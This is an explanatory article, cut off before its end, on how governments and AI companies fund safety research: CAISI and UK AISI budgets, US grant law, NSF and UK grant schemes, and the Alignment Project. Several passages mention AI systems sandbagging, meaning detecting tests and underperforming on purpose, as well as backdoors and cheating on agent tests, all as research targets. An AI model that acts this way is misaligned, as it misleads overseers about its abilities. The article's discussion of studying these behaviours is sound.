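# How governments and AI companies can work together on safety research: grants, research agreements, procurement and shared programmes

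## Who pays for AI safety research and how the law sorts public funding

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Governments, universities, charities and AI companies all do or fund some of it, and much of the work needs something that only one of them has. For example, a university team testing whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon needs the model, which a company owns, and knowledge of what making such a weapon takes, part of which governments keep secret. Public money can reach a project like this by several legal routes, and the choice of route affects who directs the research and who may use the results.

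In research on the most capable AI models, the laboratory is more likely than the government to have the money. This reverses the usual picture of public research funding and causes most of the practical difficulties.

### The parties

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Each employs its own safety researchers and chooses which of their findings to publish.

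The US government's AI testing office, a small unit in the Commerce Department, has gone by three names since 2023. It began that year as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused it on national security risks and foreign AI systems, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October Reuters was calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials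 to move to White House* (2026). A bill in Congress would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI.

Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Neither body is a regulator. Developers can legally ignore CAISI's findings, though some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory.

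Two older kinds of institution, national laboratories and universities, also matter. The US national laboratories belong to the Energy Department, but universities and companies run nearly all of them for it under long-term contracts. US law calls this arrangement a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The laboratories have supercomputers and people who have spent their careers on nuclear weapons. Universities are the usual recipients of public research money and train many of the researchers whom everyone else hires. But they can seldom afford to train a frontier model, and developers seldom let them look inside one.

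### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with weapons, and training models to behave as their makers intend. It also includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), controls that still work if the training fails, and safeguards that are hard to break. Work aimed at making a model cheaper or more capable falls outside the term, but the two can overlap, since a developer can use a good test of hacking ability to raise a model's score as well as to set limits.

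Much of the safety research that governments pay for consists of building tests. In October 2026 the AI data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it produced through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Tests for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, are further from use. IFP considers them an open research problem that could absorb many more people. It would put few government staff on tests of general ability, because it thinks industry already does those well. In June 2026 the House Science Committee added explainability and interpretability research to a bill on CAISI's duties.

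### The gap in money

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computing. IFP therefore estimates CAISI's working budget at about $15 million a year.

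UK AISI has several times CAISI's funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which added the loan to CAISI's total, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year. The difference is larger relative to the size of the two governments. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its budget to the task.

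UK AISI's extra money seems to produce results. Transformer noted that the safety documentation OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models lists multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is a crude measure of the effect of funding, because CAISI may share findings with developers privately, and its problems in 2026 went well beyond money.

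The best evidence on the developers' side is the accounts that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. US law requires a company to file these in a registration statement, Form S-1. Anthropic's expense for compute (computing power) and infrastructure was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute expense was $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

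A developer's compute serves paying customers as well as experiments, and only some of those experiments concern safety, so these sums are not a research budget. But even if only 1% of that second-quarter compute spending went to safety research, it would come to $56 million a quarter, or $224 million a year. That would be about fifteen times CAISI's total funding, not counting researchers' pay.

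Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). These included $2 billion in non-cash charges, more than a hundred times CAISI's yearly funding, for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then raised $81.3 billion in the share sale, which CBS News called a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

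Anthropic's wealth does not mean it has idle resources. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it was buying compute at short notice and high prices, and it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending. A government grant of a few million dollars would be tiny next to those sums. But the company could have sold or used any computing time it lends to outside researchers, so lending it has a real cost even for a developer with money in the bank.

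### Proposals to close it

The main bill is U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. CAISI currently exists by executive decision. The bill would establish it in statute, and the House Science Committee's text gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days from enactment to do so. The bill would also authorise spending of $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill unanimously before the end of June.

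Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. At a hearing in July he said that the amount needed "will be closer to $100 million a year". According to FedScoop, he said he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, attributed the withdrawal to a procedural rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations, in this case $20 million. Both explanations may be true, but if the second is, the $20 million reflects that ceiling more than anyone's estimate of what the work requires.

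IFP costed the staff that CAISI would need for each task it is given in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It estimated that a limited version of the office, able to run basic tests and set baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and that a version able to do everything in the plan would cost at least $84 million. IFP is campaigning for a larger CAISI, and it based its numbers on conversations with testing organisations and on staffing at bodies such as UK AISI, so they are best read as a planning estimate. The administration's own request for fiscal 2027, $27 million, is close to the lower figure, but officials drew it up before the release of two models that were markedly better at cyberattacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

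The table sets these sums against Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026, which works out at about $2.6 million an hour.

| Yearly funding | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 4 hours |
| CAISI, with its share of the loan | about $15 million | 6 hours |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 8 hours |
| IFP's limited CAISI | $26 million | 10 hours |
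| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 11 hours |
| UK AISI | about $80–90 million | 31–35 hours |
| IFP's fully equipped CAISI | at least $84 million | 33 hours |
| Obernolte's estimate | about $100 million | 39 hours |

No proposal on this list would match a developer's spending. Most of IFP's larger budget is for staff and overheads. It adds 8 per cent of that amount for compute (roughly $6 million a year) and 10 per cent for outside contracts and grants (roughly $7 million a year). An office with that budget could employ good testers and commission a handful of outside projects, but it could not train a frontier model to experiment on and would still have to ask developers for access to theirs.

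### What each side has that the other lacks

Developers have the models (including unreleased versions), the computers to run experiments on them at scale, and most of the engineers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to bring them in for "tours of duty". In its costing, IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and expects senior researchers to need more.

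Developers also know before anyone else which AI advances are coming. They keep much of this secret because of competition, and IFP says the briefings policymakers get are infrequent and sanitised. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to it.

Governments can contribute classified knowledge. Testers need to know the right answer to judge whether what a model says about nuclear or biological weapons is dangerous or only sounds dangerous, and most people with that knowledge work for governments. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests in these fields with the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Governments also have intelligence about foreign AI projects that companies cannot get.

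Governments also have legal authority, although the offices that test models do not hold it. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which no company could do to a rival. CAISI is part of the same department and seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

A government tester is also independent of the product because it has nothing to sell. A developer that tests its own model has reasons to hope for a particular result. Anthropic's legal form reduces this conflict a little, though stockholders' interests still count. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the company's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and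 a stated public purpose.

CAISI does answer to political superiors. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had no permanent head and that its officials were reporting informally to the White House. Some critics fear that the office will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. A government therefore benefits most from testers with no stake in the product when it also lets them publish their findings.

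### How US law sorts public funding

The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 sets the test for which legal instrument a US agency uses when it pays an outside body for research. Congress passed it because agencies had been using grants and contracts more or less interchangeably, sometimes to avoid the competition that purchasing rules require.

The type of agreement depends first on whom it mainly benefits. If an agency's principal purpose is to acquire goods or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government", it must use a procurement contract. If its principal purpose is to give the recipient something of value, usually money, to support or stimulate a public purpose authorised by statute, the deal is a form of assistance. The agency then uses a grant if it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it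 does. Substantial involvement includes working alongside the recipient or approving one stage of the research before the next can begin, but not ordinary supervision such as reading progress reports and checking the accounts.

The legal category of public funding can make a large difference to a project, as a hypothetical example shows. Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a university team wants $2 million over two years to find ways of detecting it, and CAISI has the money and the authority to pay.

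If the university promises to deliver a detection tool that meets an attached specification, so that CAISI can use it to examine new models, the agreement is a procurement contract, because CAISI is buying something for its own use. The university must deliver a working tool by a certain date, and it may be in breach if the research fails.

Suppose the document says that the university will investigate how to detect sandbagging and publish its methods for any developer or tester to use. CAISI will read a report each year and otherwise leave the team alone. This is a grant because its main purpose is to support research that benefits the public. The university must make an honest attempt and account properly for the money, but it can meet those obligations even if it finds that nobody can detect sandbagging reliably.

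Finally, suppose the public purpose is the same, but CAISI's scientists will design the experiments jointly with the university, run some of them on models only CAISI can access, and approve the first year's results before the second year's work starts. The arrangement is then a cooperative agreement. The researchers, the sum and the scientific question are the same in all three versions, but the university's obligations and CAISI's role differ.

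CAISI would probably use the published methods under the grant as well. That alone does not turn the grant into a purchase, because the Act classifies an award by its principal purpose. This distinction is harder to apply to safety testing. If a government office is the only body that tests models for a certain danger, it may be the only user of a method developed "for the public", and an official could justify calling the award either a grant or a purchase.

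A court can reclassify a funding agreement if its substance doesn't match the agency's label. The US housing department paid state and local agencies to administer rent subsidies under what it called cooperative agreements. In 2014 a federal appeals court held in *CMS Contract Management Services v. Massachusetts Housing Finance Agency* that these were procurement contracts, because the department was buying administrative services for itself.

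The Act has limits that matter for frontier developers. It does not give any agency the power to make grants, which has to come from another statute. It sorts deals by purpose and involvement, so it does not bar a very rich company from receiving a grant. It also has little bearing on deals in which the government is not the one giving. If a developer lends CAISI a model free of charge, for example, the test does not apply because no public money moves. Other statutes provide for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory can accept money from a company but cannot pay the company, and for flexible research agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from most purchasing rules.

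British law has no single equivalent of the 1977 Act, but it makes a similar distinction between procurement contracts and grants. The Procurement Act 2023 governs contracts under which a public body pays for goods, services or works. It does not cover grants to support research, although a grant that gives a business an economic advantage may come under the Subsidy Control Act 2022. British law has no separate category for grants in which officials share the work, so the parties set out the officials' role in the terms of the grant.

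### Five questions for any arrangement

Five plain questions are more useful than the legal category for judging whether an arrangement suits the people in it. The sandbagging project can illustrate them.

1. Who pays? In all three versions CAISI does, but a developer, a charity or a group of funders could pay instead.
2. Who supplies the scarce input? The $2 million is easy to replace. The study also needs models capable enough to sandbag, ideally with access to their internal workings, and only a developer can provide that. An in-kind contribution, meaning help in the form of model access, computing time, staff or data, may be worth far more than the cash.
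3. Who owns the results, and who may publish them? A developer may not want the world to read that its model cheats on tests. CAISI may not want to reveal how it catches one.
4. Who can leave, and at what cost? If the developer can withdraw access in the second year without penalty, the university has staff under contract and nothing to study.
5. Would the work have happened anyway? Economists call this additionality. If the developer was already running the same study with its own staff, the public money has bought a second copy, or perhaps an independent check on the first, which can be worth paying for if the public gets to see it.

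## Grants and cooperative agreements

Funders award grants to research proposals before anyone knows which ideas will work. Public funders usually publish a call, ask outside scientists to judge the proposals, and leave the winners to do the research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, ran such a competition for AI safety in 2023 and 2024.

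### The life of an award

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February of that year, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The agency planned to spend $20 million over two years. A project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if it included experiments on a working system. Only universities and non-profit research bodies could apply. In up to 15 pages, they had to explain, among other things, what "safe" would mean for their system and how they would test whether it was safe. NSF excluded work that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it perform better.

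An NSF programme officer, who is a scientist or engineer, reads each proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside experts. These experts judge how much the work could add to knowledge and how much it could benefit society. The programme officer then advises a division director on whether to fund it, and NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. A separate office checks the budget. Only a grants officer can commit the money, so a professor who hires a student after an encouraging phone call from the programme officer does so at their own risk.

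The lead researcher sends NSF a report each year. They must also submit a final report and a public summary within 120 days of the grant's end. NSF posts the summary exactly as written. If a report is missing, NSF delays further funding for everyone leading the project, including for their other proposals.

Two linked philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were NSF's partners in the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the programme's planned funding. The funders could observe the review, read the reviewers' comments with names removed, and see the project reports, but NSF alone chose the winners. The funders' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. An AI developer could accept similar terms if it wanted to pay for outside research without appearing to pick its own examiners.

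NSF announced the first awards in October 2023, five months after the deadline, giving $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other machines that learn to control something. A University of Virginia team, for example, planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then improve the software to handle them. Only two of the 11 project descriptions, one from Harvard and one from UCLA and the University of Illinois, were clearly about systems that generate text or other content. The call for proposals had come out three months after ChatGPT, when academic research on AI safety was largely about other kinds of systems.

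### When the agency joins the work

NSF planned to make these awards as standard grants, which leave the research to the recipient. Under a cooperative agreement, NSF shares the work and attaches extra financial and programme conditions.

In the sandbagging project described earlier, CAISI and the university might find after a year that their detection method works on small models but not on large ones. The university would decide what to do next under a grant, whereas under a cooperative agreement CAISI could insist on spending the second year on large models and could supply staff who had tested them before. The agreement would give the university colleagues with rare experience and a likely user for its results, but the university would also depend on an office whose priorities and director might change before the project ended.

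Carnegie Mellon University announced in September 2024 that NIST, CAISI's parent body, had awarded it $6 million for a joint research centre, AIMSEC, to develop better ways of measuring what AI systems do. The money came from a grant programme for research that fits NIST's own objectives, so a grant can still involve close collaboration. The centre's website, *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)*, lists six publications for 2025 and 14 for 2026, the latest from June. Two of the 2026 papers are directly useful to safety testers. One is about making tests of AI agents harder to cheat, and the other is about measuring very low failure rates without running an enormous number of trials. Others have little to do with frontier safety, such as a study of cultural detail in AI-written stories. The list does not separate work that the $6 million made possible from work that the same professors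 would have done anyway.

A larger NIST award went to MITRE, a non-profit company that runs several FFRDCs, including NIST's centre for cybersecurity. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million, twice CAISI's yearly appropriation, for two centres, one on AI in manufacturing and one on defending critical infrastructure from cyberattack. MITRE (2025) said it would operate both, working with companies, universities and NIST experts. NIST called the arrangement an "award" and an "agreement" without specifying its legal type, though the division of labour fits a cooperative agreement.

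Only part of the centres' work counts as safety research. They are meant to produce evaluations and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI, but their main purpose is to get industry to use AI agents. In August 2026 NIST described their first efforts as two-year sprints. The manufacturing centre had started a project that aimed to increase drone production tenfold, and the other centre aimed to develop agents that detect cyberattacks and make repairs at very high speed. It was too early to judge the results.

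CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* connected the award with the administration's wider shift from AI safety to competition with China. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told CyberScoop that such centres too often leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. His complaint applies to cooperative agreements generally, because an agency and a research body that plan the work together may answer their own questions well but miss those of the people who must use the results.

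UK AISI's Challenge Fund is legally a grant scheme, but officials play an unusually large part in shaping the research. The UK government launched the £5 million programme in March 2025. According to AI Security Institute's *Grants*, researchers at universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000. They first submitted a short expression of interest. Those who passed that stage spent about two weeks revising the full proposal with a research sponsor from UK AISI's staff, and could expect a decision within four weeks of submitting it. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's notice service, gave the closing date as 1 August 2025.

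A research sponsor can steer a university away from a question that UK AISI has already answered privately, but can also steer it towards whatever the institute finds convenient before any outsider sees the proposal. The payment terms add to the institute's control. The fund pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can usually cover salaries while it waits, but a small charity may struggle to.

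### Inventions, publication and costs

In the United States, the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, non-profits and small firms keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. They must report each invention to the funding agency, and the government receives a free licence to use it. Large companies usually get similar terms under later presidential policy. The agency can require the owner to license the invention to others in limited circumstances, for instance if the owner makes no effort to put it to use. These rules apply to both grants and cooperative agreements. If agency staff help make the invention, the government may own a share of it.

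Patents matter less in AI safety than in medicine or engineering, because the product is more often a method, a set of test questions or a piece of software. Under the terms in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), recipients own whatever they create but must make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge with the public, and must release any software under an open-source licence. The funders can agree exceptions in writing. Some projects would need an exception, because publishing a test of a model's weapons knowledge could help a developer train the model to pass, or help someone seeking that knowledge work out what to ask.

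Researchers on an ordinary US grant are generally free to publish if they credit the funder. But if the project relies on a developer's model, the developer may have its own agreement with the university that limits this freedom. The agreement may let the developer read papers before publication or keep some details secret, and a government grant does not cancel those terms.

US grants normally cover a project's reasonable costs, such as salaries, students, equipment, computing time and travel, plus a share of the university's overheads. The recipient does not normally make a profit. NSF also barred applicants to its safety programme from offering to contribute their own money, which stopped rich universities from using it to improve their chances. In the UK programme, the funders would usually pay only 80 per cent of the full cost of subcontracted work, and up to 30 per cent of a grant could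 go to partners abroad. A frontier developer would gain little from such grants, because it would have to keep government-standard accounts for money that at best covered its costs.

### The case for paying outsiders

One reason to fund outside researchers, even though developers could do much of this research faster, is trust. A university team, like a government tester, has no product to sell, and its members have a career interest in publishing what they find.

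Outsiders will also study subjects that no company has a commercial reason to fund. UK AISI's first grant programme concentrated on these, funding research into what the institute calls systemic AI safety, which means protecting hospitals, courts, workplaces and other parts of society from the effects of AI rather than making the models safer. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported in 2024 that the government had set aside £8.5 million for the programme, including £4 million for its first phase.

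The AI Security Institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications to receive up to £200,000 each, according to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the institute made its decision. The institute funded the University of Nottingham to work out how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, and the research centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator to study AI in high-hazard industries. Other projects covered AI in judicial decisions, training for union members on the risks of AI, and the effect of automation on operators' skills. A finding that automation erodes those skills would be useful to the public but awkward for a company selling the automation.

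The institute wanted these small awards to show which subjects deserved larger grants in a second phase. This is sensible in a field where nobody yet knows the best questions, but it makes the programme hard to judge by its first results, because a project that showed a subject to be unpromising would have succeeded.

### What outsiders lack

Independence is of limited use to researchers who cannot examine the system they want to study. Outsiders can pay to use released models, and can download models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They need the developer's permission to see inside the leading closed models or to try unreleased ones.

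Grants of the usual size do not solve the shortage of computing power. The largest award in NSF's safety programme, $1.5 million over four years, would cover about 35 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. UK AISI offers Challenge Fund recipients extra computing time only case by case. The shortage matters less for studies of union training or accident investigation than for work on interpretability or sandbagging, where the result may depend on how capable the model is. Larger pooled schemes, such as UK AISI's Alignment Project, try to fill the gap by combining public money with computing time from companies.

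Public programmes can also fall behind the field before they finish, as happened to part of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, set it up under the mathematician and computer scientist David "davidad" Dalrymple. The original idea was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world, which was meant to let people use the AI's plans without having to trust the AI. People would write a mathematical model of the situation and a precise statement of what must not happen. The AI would propose a plan with evidence that it satisfied the statement, and the gatekeeper would check the evidence before letting the plan go ahead.

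ARIA had intended to fund both the mathematical tools and specialised AI systems trained to use them, but it dropped the AI systems in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so it made more sense to build better tools for the next generation of general models. Under its revised plan, ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training AI systems into work on the tools. ARIA said in the same document that it also changed course because timely international agreement on using a gatekeeper had become less likely. It therefore put more weight on making society resilient to AI.

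According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now applies its tools to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become its technical adviser. The archived call for the AI training work has a cancellation notice on ARIA's website.

Moving the money was probably right. If ARIA had kept to its plan, it might have spent £18 million on specialised systems that ordinary commercial models would soon have matched. The mathematical tools were a safer use of public money because they become more useful as developers' models improve. But a funder that can change direction this quickly is a risky partner for a university, which may hire people for several years based on a programme's published aims.

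Shorter projects are another way to keep up with how fast the field changes. In 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, and NSF were planning a programme called AI Forge. According to Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, the programme would give universities about $750,000 to $3 million for projects lasting up to a year. The two agencies would govern it jointly, CAISI would be involved, and recipients would have to share their results as open source. A one-year project is less likely to go out of date, but it is too short to train a doctoral student, which is one of the main things university grants pay for.

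### Testing whether grants add anything

A funder can easily count the papers its grants produced, but it is much harder to know how many would have been written without the money. UK AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur", but every applicant has a reason to say that theirs qualifies. Comparing successful and rejected applicants does not solve the problem, because reviewers pick the stronger teams, which would probably do better with or without a grant.

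The economist Sabrina Howell avoided this problem in a study of US Department of Energy grants to small companies. The grants came from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which 11 federal agencies run. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* explains that companies first compete for an early award of about $150,000, and winners can then apply for about $1 million more. Howell obtained applications and rankings for 1995 to 2013 from the department's offices for fossil energy and for energy efficiency and renewable energy, according to NYU Stern, the business school where she worked.

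Officials had ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those at the top. A company just above the cut-off was likely to be about as good as one just below it, but only the first received money. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, singled out the method of comparing companies on either side of the cut-off, which economists call regression discontinuity, because it separates the effect of a grant from the quality of the companies that win one.

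Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found that an early award roughly doubled a company's chance of later receiving venture capital (private investment in young firms). It also greatly increased patenting and revenue. An earlier version, Howell (2014), estimated that the chance of receiving venture capital rose from 10 to 19 per cent.

Suppose the department gives early awards to 100 companies near the cut-off. About 19 of them go on to attract venture capital, but about 10 would have done so anyway. The awards cost $15 million and lead about nine more companies to attract venture capital, or about $1.7 million per additional company. Counting all 19 as the programme's achievement would roughly double its apparent effect on venture capital.

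The effects were stronger for companies more likely to be short of cash. The money itself seems to have mattered, because it let companies build and test a prototype they might not otherwise have been able to afford. Howell concluded that the awards were unlikely to have worked by showing investors which companies the government's experts thought were good.

The awards also came with very few conditions. Howell (2017) noted in slides on the same programme that the government took no share of the company, claimed no intellectual property, did not monitor the work and did not require companies to contribute their own money. Her results are therefore evidence about the effect of cash, and provide little evidence about what a government could achieve by attaching conditions to it.

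### How far this carries over to AI developers

Howell studied small private companies in energy, so her percentages can't be assumed to hold for OpenAI or Anthropic. Her explanation of why the grants worked is more useful. If public money helps most when a company cannot otherwise afford an experiment, it should do very little for Anthropic, which can already pay for any safety experiment that a normal research grant would cover.

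Developers may still leave worthwhile safety research undone because their rivals would benefit as much as they would, because the results might be embarrassing, or because the same engineers could be improving a product. More money would not change any of these reasons. If a government funded a developer's safety project, the company could put the grant towards work it had already planned and spend its own money elsewhere. The grant would add something only if its conditions made the company do something it would otherwise have refused to do, such as publishing the results or letting outsiders study the inside of a model. The public would then be paying for the company to meet those conditions, and might spend less by asking for them directly.

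The evidence is more encouraging for university teams and small safety organisations, many of which are short of money. UK AISI's awards of up to £200,000 are similar in size to the early energy awards and, like them, often fund a first test of an idea. There are still reasons to expect a different effect. Philanthropists already fund AI safety, so a government grant may replace their money instead of adding to it. A team that mainly lacks access to a model will not get far with money alone. Venture capital is also a poor measure of research meant to make everyone safer.

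Howell's figures also leave out benefits to companies that did not receive grants. In a review of the small-business programmes, Cohen (2026) argued that the Energy Department's awards can prompt related innovation by other firms. Such benefits are the main reason to fund safety research. If a university publishes a reliable way to detect sandbagging, every developer and government tester can use it, even if the university earns nothing from it.

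Governments could do much more to measure whether their AI safety grants produce work that would not have happened otherwise. UK AISI shortlisted 82 systemic safety proposals and funded 20, so it could find out how many of the other 62 went ahead without its money. The institute had also reserved the right to use a partial lottery when drawing up the shortlist. Awarding the grants themselves by lottery among proposals that reviewers considered equally good would make the comparison fairer. A single round is too small to show much, however. If grants to 20 teams raised the success rate from 10 to 19 per cent, about four would succeed instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Funders would need to combine results from several programmes and agree beforehand on what counts as success.

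## Funds that pool government and company money

A pooled fund is a research fund to which governments, companies and philanthropists contribute. Usually the companies give cash or computing time and a public body chooses the projects. The government gets a bigger research budget, and researchers can use the AI industry's money without asking a company for it. The companies get findings that outsiders are more likely to believe, because the companies did not choose the researchers.

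### The Alignment Project

The main example in AI safety is UK AISI's Alignment Project. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend and to keep them under human control. The UK government launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, ARIA and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences.

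This was a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. But ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was much bigger, at £59 million.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out a two-stage competition open to universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with no more than 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it. UK AISI's researchers judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and a proposal had to pass on all five.

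UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101. Its timetable, written before anyone knew how many people would apply, allowed one week for shortlisting.

Each shortlisted team then had three or four weeks to improve its plan and budget with a research sponsor from UK AISI's staff, as in the Challenge Fund. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals. UK AISI explained in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that this was to stop them from arguing for projects they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions and funded 60 projects. About one applicant in 13 won a grant, compared with three in five of those shortlisted, because most applicants were rejected in the quick first round.

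Under the guidance, each funder, including the donors, could score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. A company that joined at the start, as Anthropic and AWS did, could therefore have favoured the projects it liked.

OpenAI joined later, when most of the judging was over. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection and would pay for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. The timing makes this easier to believe.

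Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to organisations that give or receive its money. UK AISI said that the advisers would guide the fund's direction and research focus. One of them, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. UK AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the advisers may have had no say over individual awards. But when UK AISI announced the LawZero grant, it did not mention that Bengio was an adviser, though it could easily have done so.

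### What the researchers received

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and covered all eligible project costs. Recipients could also get credits for cloud computing and for querying commercial AI models. AWS and Anthropic supplied computing resources at the launch. These in-kind contributions ease the shortage of computing power but do not give access to the internals of closed models.

Recipients of Alignment Project funding own what they invent, but the programme gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that right on to others. Any limits on publication depend on the research project and who funds it. Companies that applied could receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant, and UK AISI warned that venture investors might want to keep commercially sensitive results private.

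One grant went to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research institute. According to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), the grant pays for five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Sandbagging depends on this ability.

LawZero is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue aims of its own. Another component tracks the source and reliability of text from the web, which should help the model distinguish fact from opinion.

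Other projects are more theoretical. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules, incentives and deliberate forgetting could shape the behaviour of AI systems. Work like this doesn't need access to unreleased models, which is part of why it appeals to OpenAI. The company argued that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore conceptual questions that don't fit any company's plans. This division is sensible, but it leaves companies in charge of the experiments whose results could embarrass them most.

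### OpenAI's share and the second round

In February 2026 the fund grew by £12 million to £27 million as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is 21 per cent of the total and nearly half of the new money.

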